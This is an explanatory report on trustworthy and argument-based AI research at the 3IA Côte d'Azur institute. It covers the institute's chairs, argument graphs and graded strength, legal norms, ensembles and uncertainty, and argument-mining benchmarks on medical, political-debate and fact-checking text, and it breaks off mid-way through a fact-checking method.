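# Trustworthy, explainable and argument-based AI research at the 3IA Côte d'Azur institute

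## The institute, its chairs and how an argument graph works

3IA Côte d'Azur is an artificial intelligence (AI) institute on the French Riviera, with researchers in Nice and the Sophia Antipolis technology park. It funds research, trains students and works with companies. Université Côte d'Azur leads it. The partners listed in 3IA Côte d'Azur's *The institute* include Inria (the national institute for computer science), CNRS (the main public research body), the engineering school EURECOM, the medical research institute Inserm and Skema Business School.

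The idea for the institute came from a report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, which recommended a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes. President Emmanuel Macron drew on that report for the national AI strategy of 29 March 2018, according to ActuIA's *Official launch of the AI Cluster 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030*. France created four institutes the following year. Besides Côte d'Azur, they are in Paris, Grenoble and Toulouse, according to AEF info's *Clusters IA*.

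On 21 May 2024 Macron announced that the Côte d'Azur institute had won a further label, "IA-Cluster", and with it a second round of public money. The state cut the planned total from €500 million to €360 million before the selection was over, and shortened the projects from seven years to five, according to *IA Cluster*, the selection report of the national research funding agency (ANR). Nine projects shared the money. The Ministère de la Culture's *France 2030 AI as an accelerator and differentiator for innovation* lists €20 million for the Côte d'Azur, the same as for Toulouse, Rennes and Paris-Saclay, and €75 million for the Paris institute PR[AI]RIE.

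One of the jury's two presidents was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of AI. His role is weak evidence that safety influenced the selection, because the jury graded the full proposals under nine headings, including training, research and innovation, governance and environmental impact, and none of them was safety.

### The chairs

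A chair at the institute is a grant, and its holder keeps an ordinary job at a university or research body. Under 3IA Côte d'Azur's 2026 *Call for applications*, a chair lasts four years. A senior holder gets a premium of €7,200 a year and up to €15,000 a year for running costs, while a junior holder gets €5,400 and up to €6,000. In return, holders give half their working time to the institute and teach at least 32 hours of AI a year. These sums do not pay for a laboratory, and the more valuable part of the package is probably the right to compete for the institute's doctoral and postdoctoral positions, since doctoral students do much of the work in this field.

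The institute sorts its chairs into three axes, which cover health, "smart and secure spaces", and general methods ("Core elements of AI"). The general methods axis has four themes. One of them, "Interpretable, explainable and trustable AI", covers traceable ways of representing knowledge, certified algorithms, data security, and standards and future legislation for AI. The other three are knowledge representation and reasoning, statistical and deep learning, and AI that works under constraints such as small data.

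3IA Côte d'Azur's *Chairs* groups the holders by axis, not by theme, so the selection below is based on each holder's declared topic. The two former holders are listed in the institute's *Former 3IA Axis 1 Chairs*, and the renewals in its *Introducing the 3IA Côte d’Azur IA-Cluster Chairholders and Fellows (2025)*.

| Holder | Dates | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Serena Villata (CNRS) | since 2019 | Artificial argumentation for humans |
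| Elena Cabrio (Université Côte d'Azur) | since 2021, renewed November 2025 | Advanced natural language understanding |
| Fabien Gandon (Inria) | since 2019 | Combining artificial and human intelligence on the web |
| Marco Lorenzi (Inria) | since 2019 | Interpretability and security of statistical learning in healthcare |
| Pierre-Alexandre Mattei (Inria) | since 2021, renewed November 2025 | "Dirty data": learning from incomplete or messy records |
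| Adrian Raftery (University of Washington) | since 2026 | Bayesian model selection and uncertainty in AI models |
| Maurizio Filippone (EURECOM) | 2019–2023 | Probabilistic machine learning |
| Marco Gori (University of Siena) | 2019–2023 | Learning and reasoning with constraints |

These researchers work on different problems. Filippone and Raftery study how much confidence to place in a model's output, and Mattei studies how missing data values affect a model. Lorenzi aims to build medical models that doctors can interpret, and also works on federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Gori looked for a single mathematical framework in which a system could both learn from examples and respect logical rules. Gandon formalises knowledge so that people and different kinds of programs can use it together on the web.

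Trustworthy AI is a minority strand of the axis. Most of the other current chairs work on general machine learning: the topology of data sets, synthetic video, sparse neural networks, and training spread over many computers. Jean-Charles Régin, who designs explainable decision-making procedures, is a partial exception. Greger Ottosson of IBM, who held an affiliate chair from 2021 to 2023, worked on explaining business decisions that combine a model's predictions with written rules.

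### Villata, Cabrio and the MARIANNE team

Villata published her research programme before she held the chair, in *Artificial Argumentation for Humans* (Villata, 2018). The paper starts from the social, economic and legal worries raised by progress in AI, and calls for methods to support "transparent intelligent machine deliberation". It describes argumentation as a "mandatory element" of autonomous machines that could deliver it. This now looks wrong as a prediction about how engineers would build capable systems, since language models argue fluently without a built-in formal model of argument. A more modest idea still holds, which is that a person can check an argument far more easily than the inner workings of a neural network.

 

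Cabrio's chair deals with what debaters leave unsaid and with how a debate changes as it goes on. In practice the two chairs form one programme, since Cabrio co-wrote nine of the ten 2024 works on Villata's publication list.

Both belong to MARIANNE, a joint team of Inria and the university's I3S laboratory. It split off from Wimmics, an older team in the same laboratory, on 1 January 2025, according to the dated notes of Deborah Dore, a doctoral student in the group. MARIANNE describes three lines of work:

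- **Mining** arguments means finding them in text. The team considers the structures that programs have extracted so far "still quite simple" beside what its applications need.
- **Judging** them covers the wording (a reply to fake news should be short and free of repetition) as well as an argument's place among its rivals.
- **Generating** them means writing explanations and counter-arguments, at first as single statements and later in dialogue with a user.

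The texts come from medicine, law, political debate and social media. In December 2025 Villata also won a European Research Council grant for PANDORA, a project that will extend argument mining to sound, images and video. Grants of this type are worth up to €2 million over five years. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, current systems struggle with implicit or incomplete arguments.

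Villata has been the institute's scientific director since 1 November 2025, after nearly five years as deputy (3IA Côte d'Azur, 2025). She also holds one of the institute's grants, though an international jury ranks the applications for chairs. She sits on two national bodies that give her a voice in policy but do not regulate. The AI and Digital Council advises the French government, which may consult it on draft digital legislation. Its appointed members serve unpaid for two-year terms, renewable once. The national digital ethics committee has twenty members and is led by the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, according to CCNEN's *Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination de ses membres* (2025).

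### Argument graphs

Suppose a doctor writes, "She probably has pneumonia, because she has a fever and a crackling sound in the left lung." The *claim* is that the patient has pneumonia. The fever and the crackling are *premises*, or reasons, that *support* the claim. If a colleague objects that the X-ray is clear, the objection *attacks* the claim. *Argument mining* is the attempt to make a computer find where each statement begins and ends in ordinary text, whether it is a claim or a premise, and which other statements it supports or attacks. The result is an *argument graph*, a diagram with arguments as points and attacks or supports as arrows.

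The standard method for deciding which arguments in a graph to accept comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. His 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, uses only the attacks between arguments, not their content. An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of the set attacks the attacker.

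Take three arguments:

- A: the patient has pneumonia.
- B: the X-ray is clear. B attacks A.
- C: the X-ray was taken too early to show anything. C attacks B.

The most cautious way to apply the rule starts from nothing and adds only what it must.

1. Nothing attacks C, so C needs no defence and stands.
2. C attacks B, and no argument attacks C in return. B falls.
3. B was the only attacker of A, and C has answered it. A stands.
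4. Another pass adds nothing new, so the procedure stops with A and C.

Dung also defined less cautious ways of choosing a set, but in this example they all select the same one. A cannot be accepted without C, because only C attacks B. B conflicts with both A and C, so it cannot be accepted with either. It also cannot be accepted alone, because it does not attack C back.

Adding an argument can change the verdict. Let D be "the X-ray was taken on the fourth day, which is late enough", and let D attack C. D is then accepted and C rejected, so B is accepted and A rejected. If the hospital's records are contradictory, so that C and D attack each other, the cautious procedure accepts nothing, because every argument has an attacker. A bolder reader may accept either C and A or D and B, but the graph gives no reason to choose one pair over the other.

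"A stands" means only that A has survived the objections raised so far. The patient may still not have pneumonia. "B falls" means that the clear X-ray no longer counts against the diagnosis, even though the X-ray is still clear. The rule is applied to the arrows as given, so a mining program that misses one attack can reverse the verdict. The rule also treats weak and strong objections alike, which is why some researchers prefer graded strength, where each argument gets a number instead of a plain verdict.

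### Plausible and faithful explanations

An argument can also serve as an explanation of what an AI system did. The definitions collected in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the model's decision process.

Suppose a program reads chest X-rays and reports pneumonia. When a doctor asks for a reason, it prints "the lower left lung is cloudy". This explanation is plausible because a radiologist would find it convincing. But suppose the program actually relied on the mark that portable X-ray machines leave in the corner of the picture. Hospitals use those machines for patients too ill to walk, who have pneumonia more often. The faithful explanation is then "the picture carries the portable machine's mark". No doctor would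 accept this as a medical reason, but the hospital needs to know it before relying on the program.

Asking people is enough to test plausibility, but testing faithfulness requires an intervention, such as erasing the mark and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are dangerous. In experiments on predicting reoffending and on credit decisions, researchers have used them to hide a model's reliance on race or sex.

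Argument graphs have a narrow advantage here. If a program decides by Dung's rule, the steps from C to B to A are the computation itself, so anyone who reads them has a faithful account of that decision. The account does not explain how the neural network read the doctor's notes and drew the arrows. When a language model answers first and writes an argument for its answer afterwards, even an excellent argument may have had no part in producing the answer.

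## Mathematical work on argument strength, legal rules, uncertainty and robustness

Most of the mathematical results below depend on assumptions that a real hospital or court may not satisfy. Only empirical evidence can show whether a deployed system meets those assumptions.

### Graded strength

In the pneumonia example, Dung's method accepts the diagnosis (A) because the early X-ray (C) answers the clear X-ray (B). It gives A the same standing as C, which nobody has challenged. Graded methods separate the two. The computer scientists Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed a simple one, now known as the h-categoriser:

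strength of an argument = 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths)

C has no attackers, so its strength is 1. B has one attacker of strength 1, so its strength is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A's only attacker is B, so A's strength is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. B keeps half its strength, although Dung's method rejects it outright. A second attacker of strength 1 would lower A's strength to 2/5.

The 2/3 is not the probability that the patient has pneumonia, and it depends heavily on the choice of rule. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, compare four rules, which give these scores on the pneumonia graph:

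| Rule | What lowers an argument's score | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser | The summed strength of its attackers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Max-based | Its strongest attacker only | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Card-based | Mainly the number of attackers, then their average strength | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Counting (damping factor 0.98) | Attackers set against defenders, with nearer ones weighing more | 0.02 | 0.98 |

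All four rules rank C above A and A above B. But a hospital that acted on every claim that scored above 0.5 would act on the diagnosis under three of the rules and ignore it under the card-based one.

### How much one argument changes another's score

A doctor who sees a score of 0.67 will want to know which arguments moved it. Delobelle and Villata, in *Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, proposed a measure in 2019. For a set of arguments X and a target y:

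impact of X on y = (strength of y after deleting X's direct attackers) − (strength of y after deleting X)

Deleting X's attackers puts X at full strength, so their influence is attributed to them rather than to X. C has no attackers, so the first term is A's current score, which is 2/3 under the h-categoriser. Without C, B rises to 1 and A falls to 1/2, so C's impact on A is 2/3 − 1/2 = +1/6. For B, the first term is A's score without C (1/2) and the second is A's score without B (1), so B's impact is −1/2.

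Like erasing the machine's mark from the X-ray, this is a test by intervention, and here the answer is exact.

However, the impacts of individual arguments do not always add up to their joint impact. Suppose two unanswered objections attack the same claim. The h-categoriser gives the claim 1/3. Deleting either objection raises it to 1/2, so each has an impact of −1/6. Deleting both raises it to 1, so their joint impact is −2/3, twice the sum of their individual impacts. Under the counting rule, each objection has an impact of −0.49 and the pair has an impact of −0.98, which does add up. Delobelle and Villata called this property Balanced Impact and stated that the counting rule always has it. If so, an argument's score would be 1 plus the individual impacts of all the arguments in the graph.

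The 2019 paper included no proof of that proposition, and it is false. Al Anaissy and colleagues, who include Delobelle but not Villata, found a counterexample with eleven arguments. Under a corrected version of the measure, two of these arguments have individual impacts of −0.327 and −0.034, but their combined impact is −0.327. One of them affects the target only through the other, so deleting it has no further effect once the other is gone.

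The original measure assigns a self-attacking argument zero impact on its own score, even though nothing else could have lowered that score. The corrected version deletes the attacks on X but keeps the attackers, which gives a more sensible impact of −0.382.

Al Anaissy and colleagues also offer an alternative based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. In this case, the players are the attacks on an argument. In the example with two unanswered objections, removing an objection first raises the claim's strength by 1/6, and removing it second raises it by 1/2. Each objection's share is the average, 1/3, and the two shares add up to the 2/3 that the claim had lost. For an argument further away, the method multiplies the shares along each path to the target,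 then counts the product as positive for a defender and negative for an attacker.

On the pneumonia graph, this gives C the same +1/6 as before but B only −1/3. The deletion measure counts the harm B would do if nothing attacked it, while the Shapley-based one counts the harm B does after C has weakened it. Both are reasonable. The deletion impacts sum to −1/3, which is the strength A has lost, whereas the Shapley-based impacts sum to −1/6 unless one rescales them.

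The 2025 paper sets out nine principles for comparing the measures. One is that an argument with no path to the target should have no impact on it. The Shapley-based measure satisfies all nine principles with three of the four scoring rules. The corrected deletion measure fails the Balanced Impact principle with all four. In an invented city-council debate about diesel cars, the two measures still identify the same councillor as the strongest opponent. Neither paper tests whether these numbers help a person understand a decision.

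### Conflicting rules in law

Legal rules also conflict, and their strength often comes from rank. Suppose one rule requires a hospital to keep patients' records confidential, but a higher-ranking rule requires it to disclose a record when a court orders it to. If a court does so, the rules support opposite conclusions, so the two arguments attack each other and Dung's cautious procedure accepts neither. Taking rank into account removes the weaker argument's attack, so the procedure then accepts disclosure.

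In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017; journal version 2019), Liao, Oren, Villata and a colleague work out this translation in general. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x is obligatory if a holds. An argument is a chain of norms that starts from a known fact.

Chains are where ranking becomes difficult. In a puzzle from the logic of obligation, Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors. The Captain, who ranks lowest, wants the heating on in winter. The Major wants the window shut in winter. The Colonel, who ranks highest, wants the window open whenever the heating is on. It is winter, and three established procedures give the corporal different orders:

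| Procedure | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Apply the highest-ranking norm whose condition already holds, then repeat | Heating on, window shut |
| Reduction | Guess a result, drop the conditions of the norms it triggers, and keep the guess if Greedy returns it | Heating on, window open |
| Optimization | Go down the ranks and keep each norm that causes no conflict with those already kept | Window shut, no duty to heat |

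In the argument graph, the argument for opening the window uses the Captain's norm followed by the Colonel's, and the argument against it uses only the Major's. If a chain of norms is as strong as its last link, the window is opened because the Colonel outranks the Major. If it is as strong as its weakest link, the window stays shut because the Major outranks the Captain.

Liao and colleagues prove that when no two norms have the same rank, the weakest-link comparison reproduces Greedy and the last-link comparison reproduces Reduction. Reproducing Optimization requires extra attacks on any argument that uses a discarded norm. A programmer can therefore replace any of the three procedures with an argument graph, which a person can inspect, without changing the resulting obligations.

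The proof gives no reason to prefer one of the three answers, which is what a lawyer would argue about. Its condition is also hard to meet, since two statutes often have equal rank. The paper leaves out permissions and, deliberately, anything an order only implies. For example, the Colonel might well want the heating off if the window has to stay shut.

Someone also has to write the law as formal norms and keep them up to date. This work is a recurring problem in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, a 2022 review by Villata, Araszkiewicz and colleagues of the third decade of the field's main journal. One of the reviewers, discussing a system for managing Italian legislation, concludes that acquiring and maintaining legal knowledge caused more difficulty than the technology did.

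The review describes a major shift from symbolic methods, such as the norm graphs above, to machine learning on legal text. Six of the eight papers it discusses use machine learning, for tasks that include predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and finding potentially unfair clauses in contracts. The eight papers are only a selection, but the reviewers call the growth of machine learning the decade's most significant feature. Work on norms and on arguing from precedent also continued.

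Villata and colleagues consider the lack of explanation an important limitation of systems that predict judgments, because the predictions come without a legal justification. Karl Branting and others address this by using machine learning only to identify the legally relevant factors in a case, then applying older methods of explanation to those factors. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, although any errors in identifying the factors will carry over into the explanation.

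### Uncertainty and ensembles

A neural network can report a 90% chance of pneumonia on the basis of very little relevant data. Bayesian inference is a way to make the reported confidence reflect how much the data have settled. It treats the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as unknown. A *prior* gives the probability of each setting of the weights before any data arrive. Bayes's rule then updates it:

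probability of the weights given the data ∝ probability of the data given the weights × prior probability of the weights

The prediction is the average of the outputs of all possible settings, weighted by their updated probabilities. Suppose there are two settings, equally likely at first. The observed data have a probability of 0.03 under the first and 0.01 under the second, so the settings' updated probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. If their outputs for a new patient's chance of pneumonia are 0.9 and 0.5, the combined prediction is 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

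Nobody can compute that average exactly for real networks, which can have millions of weights. Choosing a prior is also difficult. A doctor may expect the risk of pneumonia to change smoothly with temperature, but has no opinion about the value of any single weight. A prior that looks harmless on the weights can imply odd beliefs about the outputs, and even a correct application of Bayes's rule then starts from those beliefs. According to 3IA Côte d'Azur, the aims of Filippone's chair included better interpretability, lower energy use, and practical, scalable tools for quantifying uncertainty accurately.

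An ensemble is a way to average over several versions of a model with less computation. *Ensembles in machine learning* (Mattei, 2026) uses two common examples. Deep ensembles train the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off a random part of it at each prediction.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that adding a model to an ensemble that averages predictions never increases the expected loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) under two conditions. The loss must be *convex*, meaning that the penalty for an average of predictions is never larger than the average of their penalties. The models must also be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order makes no statistical difference. Mattei and Garreau credit the theorem to Albert Marshall and Frank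 Proschan, who proved a version of it in 1965 in a different context.

For example, three models might assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to melanoma in a patient who has it. The squared error, which is convex, then measures how wrong each model is.

- One model picked at random has an average loss of (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49)/3 = 0.22.
- The three possible pairs predict 0.75, 0.6 and 0.45, with an average loss of 0.175.
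- All three together predict 0.6, with a loss of 0.16.

The proof generalises this pattern. The average of three predictions is also the average of the three pairwise averages, so with a convex loss, its loss is at most the average loss of the pairs. The best single model, with a loss of 0.01, beats the full ensemble, so the theorem is useful only when one cannot tell in advance which model is best.

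The theorem also requires the models to be exchangeable. If the third model is a copy of the first, adding it can increase the average loss, because the first model's errors count twice. The theorem also does not cover boosting, which builds each model to depend on the earlier ones. Even when both conditions hold, the gains can shrink quickly. For squared error and independent models, adding a tenth model gives one forty-fifth of the gain from adding a second.

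The bigger practical limitation is that the plain error rate is not convex. Suppose each model independently gives the right answer 60% of the time and the majority decides. The error rate is 40% with one model, 64% with two if a tie counts as an error, and 35.2% with three. The Marquis de Condorcet noted this problem with even numbers in 1785. If each model is right only 40% of the time, going from one model to three raises the error rate from 60% to 64.8%. Mattei and Garreau prove a general version for large ensembles of independent models. Under further technical conditions, adding models keeps improving good ensembles and worsening bad ones.

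They tested this on small images of melanomas and harmless skin growths that look similar. They trained a network on 1,548 images and applied Monte Carlo dropout to 443 others. As the ensemble grew, its cross-entropy (a convex loss that penalizes confident mistakes) fell steadily. Its accuracy showed no clear overall trend, rising on the images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and falling on the rest. A hospital that enlarges its ensemble may therefore get better probabilities on average but miss some melanomas more consistently.

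The convex result is unusually strong for machine learning in that it applies to each image separately. The only randomness is in the models, so the result holds for an image from an unfamiliar clinic as well as for one that resembles the training data. It does not show that the loss on a given image is low. Mattei's follow-up work with Razafindralambo and others extends the study of ensembles to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

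Raftery works on Bayesian model selection, which applies the same arithmetic to whole network designs. Suppose the data have probability 0.03 under a shallow network and 0.01 under a deep one, each averaged over that network's own prior. The data would then favour the shallow network by three to one, though a different prior could reverse that result. Raftery's chair began only in 2026, and 3IA Côte d'Azur describes its programme but no findings. Half of the programme is about climate assessment, including forecasts of international migration.

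### Manipulated inputs and withdrawn data

Averaging gives little protection against someone who deliberately alters an image so that every model in the ensemble misclassifies it. Logical rules can catch some of these attacks. In Gori's theory, rules and labelled training examples are both *constraints* on what the system may output. For instance, the rule "every melanoma is a skin lesion" adds a penalty whenever a classifier scores "melanoma" higher than "skin lesion". If someone alters a picture so that "melanoma" scores 0.9 while "skin lesion" stays at 0.2, the outputs break the rule and the program can reject the picture.

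The check guarantees only that accepted outputs obey the rules. It will not catch an attacker who raises both scores together, or a mistake that happens to be consistent with the rules. The protection the rules give depends on how many there are and whether the attacker knows them, and it has to be measured by experiment.

Lorenzi's chair deals with the protection of medical data. One of its aims is to apply approximate Bayesian methods to federated learning, for brain images and genetic data held at several centres. In a typical federated system, a server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' data and returns the updated weights. The server then averages the weights and starts another round. The weights can still carry information about the patients.

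Suppose a hospital later withdraws its consent. If the shared model were just the average of three hospitals' figures, 10, 20 and 60, removing the third would be easy, and the average would drop from 30 to 15. Removing a hospital from a neural network is harder, because its first update changed the model that all the others trained on in the next round. Subtracting the hospital's updates does not undo that effect. Retraining from scratch without the hospital does, but it means repeating all the training.

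*Unlearning* methods aim to remove the hospital's influence with less computation than retraining from scratch. One approach is to return to an earlier round, add random noise to hide what remains of that influence, and train again from there. The usual guarantee is statistical, meaning that an observer should be almost unable to tell the result from a model that never used the hospital's data. Proving this requires a limit on how far that data could have moved the weights, which is much easier to establish for convex losses than for deep networks. The guarantee also covers only the new model, so copies that other hospitals saved in earlier rounds still carry the influence of the withdrawn data.

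## Tests on annotated medical, political and news text

Before anyone can apply Dung's rule to a doctor's notes, a program has to turn the notes into claims, premises and arrows. Researchers test such programs in much the same way in every field. People mark the claims, premises and links between them in a collection of texts. A model learns from most of the marked texts, and the researchers compare its marks on the remaining, "held-out" texts with the human ones.

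The usual score is F1. Suppose people marked ten claims in the held-out texts, and the program marks eight passages as claims, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.9 / 1.35 = 0.67

Most of the studies below report a macro-average, the mean of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Some studies require the program to find a whole passage, others score it word by word, and some ignore whether it called the passage a claim or a premise. Two scores are comparable only if they measure the same thing on the same texts.

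The human marks are also open to dispute, so researchers measure how far annotators agree. A common measure is kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of statements and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them* (2026), Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues report that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model scored 0.893 on student essays, above the human ceiling of 0.886, which reflects how closely two people's labels match. They rightly decline to call the model better than people, since it had only learned one set of labels well. The lead also depends on the scoring method. The model has to copy out the essay while inserting tags, and the first score ignored the words that followed a copying error. When the researchers realigned the text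 and counted those words, the model's score fell to 0.845, below both the human ceiling and the 0.867 scored by a 2017 system built on hand-designed features.

### Medicine

ANTIDOTE was a European project on explainable AI for medicine whose partners included Cabrio and Villata's group and the University of the Basque Country. Agerri, Alonso and colleagues (2023) report in *HiTZ@Antidote* that, when the project was under way, the only medical collection with argument labels was a set of English clinical trials. The project needed texts in which doctors argue for the right diagnosis and against the wrong ones.

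Spain's health ministry publishes the multiple-choice exam for doctors who want to enter specialist training, and volunteer doctors at the site CasiMedicos write explanations of the answers. For *CasiMedicos-Arg*, Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024) labelled the arguments in 558 of these cases in English translation. They then transferred the labels to the Spanish, French and Italian versions by matching words, and native speakers corrected the result. The collection has 5,021 claims, 2,313 premises, 2,431 support relations and 1,106 attack relations. The team left out 64 other cases, some because they had no explanation and some because the exam asked for the wrong option, which would have reversed the support and attack relations.

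Facts about the patient are labelled as premises, while general medical facts are labelled as claims, even if the doctor offers them as reasons. For example, the statement that about 10% of cases of erythema nodosum (a painful skin inflammation) occur with inflammatory bowel disease is a claim. This convention partly explains why claims outnumber premises by two to one.

The doctors' explanations alone contain 3,003 claims and 470 premises, a ratio of more than six to one. Doctors seldom repeat symptoms already listed in the exam question, so a program that read only the explanations would find many conclusions with no stated evidence.

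Sviridova and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 100 cases, using F1 instead of kappa. F1 for whole passages was 0.77 for claims and 0.66 for premises. For individual words, it was 0.92 and 0.89, so the annotators mostly disagreed about where a passage begins and ends.

The best model was Mistral 7B, a small general-purpose language model from 2023, so the scores are now dated. It scored 0.83 in English, against 0.76 for a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and 0.80–0.81 for two models adapted to medical text. When it was trained on all four languages, it scored 0.82 in Spanish and French and 0.81 in Italian. When it was trained on English alone, its French score dropped to 0.71 and varied widely between training runs, so a hospital in Nice would need labelled French text to train it.

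All these scores measure how well models find claims and premises. The team labelled the supports and attacks but did not test whether a model could predict them, and Dung's rule uses only attacks.

Molinet and colleagues took a different approach to medical explanation in 2024. Their program takes a clinical case and a list of correct and incorrect diagnoses. It extracts the symptoms, looks them up in the Human Phenotype Ontology (a database that links symptoms to diseases), and fills in a sentence template. The explanation might be that a diagnosis is right because the patient has most of its typical symptoms, or wrong because those symptoms are missing. Sviridova and colleagues consider such explanations more verifiable, since a reader can check each link in the database, but object that they aren't based on a model of argument.

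A more basic limitation is that the program starts with the correct answer. This suits a medical student who wants to know why option 3 is wrong, but it does not explain how any AI system reached a diagnosis. In the terms used earlier, the explanation is plausible, but faithfulness does not apply because there is no system's decision to explain.

### Political debates

The group's best-known collection consists of televised US presidential and vice-presidential debates. Haddadan, Cabrio and Villata published the first version in 2019, covering debates up to 2016. A later version added the 2020 debates, bringing the total to 44. Other teams have since reused the collection.

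Political debate is harder to label than an exam answer because speakers interrupt each other, leave premises out and wander between topics. The data are also unbalanced, with 21,689 supports and only 3,835 attacks counted by Dore, Cabrio and Villata (2025) in *RooseBERT*, so a model has few attacks to learn from. The models they examined in detail did worst on attacks, which is a weakness in a tool meant to build argument graphs.

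#### Fallacies

Goffredo and colleagues used the debates to study fallacies in 2022. They labelled 1,628 fallacious arguments in 31 debates and sorted them into six classes:

- *ad hominem*, an attack on the person instead of the argument
- appeal to authority
- appeal to emotion
- false cause, which treats one event as the cause of another without good grounds
- slippery slope, which predicts a chain of disasters from a small first step
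- slogan, a short phrase meant to stir the audience

Their model took a passage already known to be fallacious and identified the type of fallacy. It did better when it also received the claims, premises and links around the passage, and it beat standard baselines, as Elguendouze and colleagues note. In 2023 the group added the Trump–Biden debate and moved to a harder, more realistic task, in which the program must find the fallacies in running text before classifying them. The group's later tool, DISPUTool 3.0, also tries to repair them (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025).

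FALCON, by Chaves, Cabrio and Villata, is a similar collection of tweets about COVID-19, labelled for fallacies. Its six classes are *ad hominem*, loaded language, appeal to fear, appeal to ridicule, hasty generalisation and false dilemma, which overlap only partly with the classes used for debates. A tweet can have several labels. Using different classes for different kinds of text is reasonable, but it means that a fallacy detector built for debates cannot be used on social media without changes.

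A fallacy label is also weak evidence of whether a statement is true. For example, "My opponent is a liar, and unemployment is rising" contains an *ad hominem* attack, but unemployment may well be rising.

#### RooseBERT and its rivals

BERT is a language model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary English. Dore and colleagues suspected that a model trained on political speech would handle political argument better, so they trained the same design on 11 gigabytes of debates from parliaments, the United Nations and US presidential campaigns. The resulting model, RooseBERT, predicted hidden words in debates much better than BERT. It also distinguished positive from negative speeches in the British parliament more accurately (0.80 against 0.69). The gain was smaller for finding claims and premises in the US debates, where RooseBERT scored 0.63 and BERT 0.61.

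One of their own checks casts doubt on even that small gain. They retrained a version of RooseBERT without the US debates, which make up 16 megabytes of the 11 gigabytes. Its score for claims and premises fell from 0.63 to 0.52, well below plain BERT. Dore and colleagues call this a moderate drop and conclude that the model generalises well. This holds for most of their tasks, including predicting links between arguments, but the score for claims and premises seems to have depended on those few transcripts. The transcripts probably included many of the test debates, although without the labels.

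Two studies from 2026 use larger language models, which rewrite the text with tags around each claim and premise. One is by Elguendouze and colleagues of the Côte d'Azur group, and the other, *Who Argues What?*, is by La Cava, Monea and Greco of the University of Calabria. The Calabria models also tag the people, parties, places and laws that speakers mention, so readers can see whom or what a claim is about.

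The three studies divide the debates differently and score different things, so the figures in this table can be compared along a row but not down a column:

| Study | What the score counts | BERT-type model | Fine-tuned language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dore and colleagues | Claims and premises, 1960–2020 | 0.63 (RooseBERT) | 0.08 |
| Elguendouze and colleagues | Claims and premises, 1960–2016 | 0.47 (RoBERTa, DeBERTa) | 0.71–0.76 |
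| La Cava and colleagues | Boundaries of arguments only, 1960–2020 | 0.53 (RooseBERT, retrained) | 0.71–0.75 |
| La Cava and colleagues | Claims and premises, 1960–2020 | 0.39 (RooseBERT, retrained) | 0.55–0.58 |

The score of 0.08 is an outlier. Models from Google, Mistral and Meta all got exactly this score, although the same three scored between 0.40 and 0.57 on United Nations speeches. A fault in the output format or word matching seems a more likely cause than a shared inability to find arguments. The two later studies support this interpretation, and both find that larger models perform clearly better.

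Much of RooseBERT's deficit in the Calabrian test comes from identifying the boundaries of arguments. It scored 0.11 on the first word of a claim, against 0.54 for the Calabrian team's best model, but 0.53 against 0.61 on the words that follow. La Cava and colleagues had split the debates by speaker's turn, so a model could be trained on one part of an exchange and tested on another. When they instead set aside nine whole debates for testing, their models' scores fell by only 2.4 to 5.0%.

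Even the number of claims in the collection differs between papers. Elguendouze and colleagues count about 29,000 in the debates up to 2016. Dore and colleagues count 25,078 in the longer version, and La Cava and colleagues, who cleaned the labels and removed duplicates, count 17,289. Adding debates should not reduce the number of claims, so the teams must have processed the labels differently.

Elguendouze and colleagues left out systems such as GPT-5.5, so these results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 could do. They chose small models because they wanted to measure the effect of their training method and because anyone can run and inspect such models. Without that training, the same models scored below 0.23 when given instructions and at most one example.

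### Fact-checking

A program can correctly label every claim in a debate without determining which ones are true. In *When automated fact-checking meets argumentation*, Wang, Cabrio and Villata (2025) tried to use arguments as evidence for fact-checking.

Wang and colleagues started from statements that the American site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Each statement comes with a short justification by a professional fact-checker, from which an earlier team had removed phrases that give away the verdict. Wang and colleagues examined 3,934 of these pairs and kept 2,832, dropping the rest mostly because the justification was too thin to support any verdict.

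They used four kinds of link because the evidence on a half-true statement typically supports or attacks it only in part. One statement in the collection criticises Barack Obama for calling the threat from Iran "tiny". The fact-checker replies that Obama never said so, which attacks the statement, but adds that he called the threat tiny compared with that of the Soviet Union, which partially supports it.

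The main method then works as follows:

1. A language model with built-in factual knowledge turns the statement and its justification into a list of numbers.
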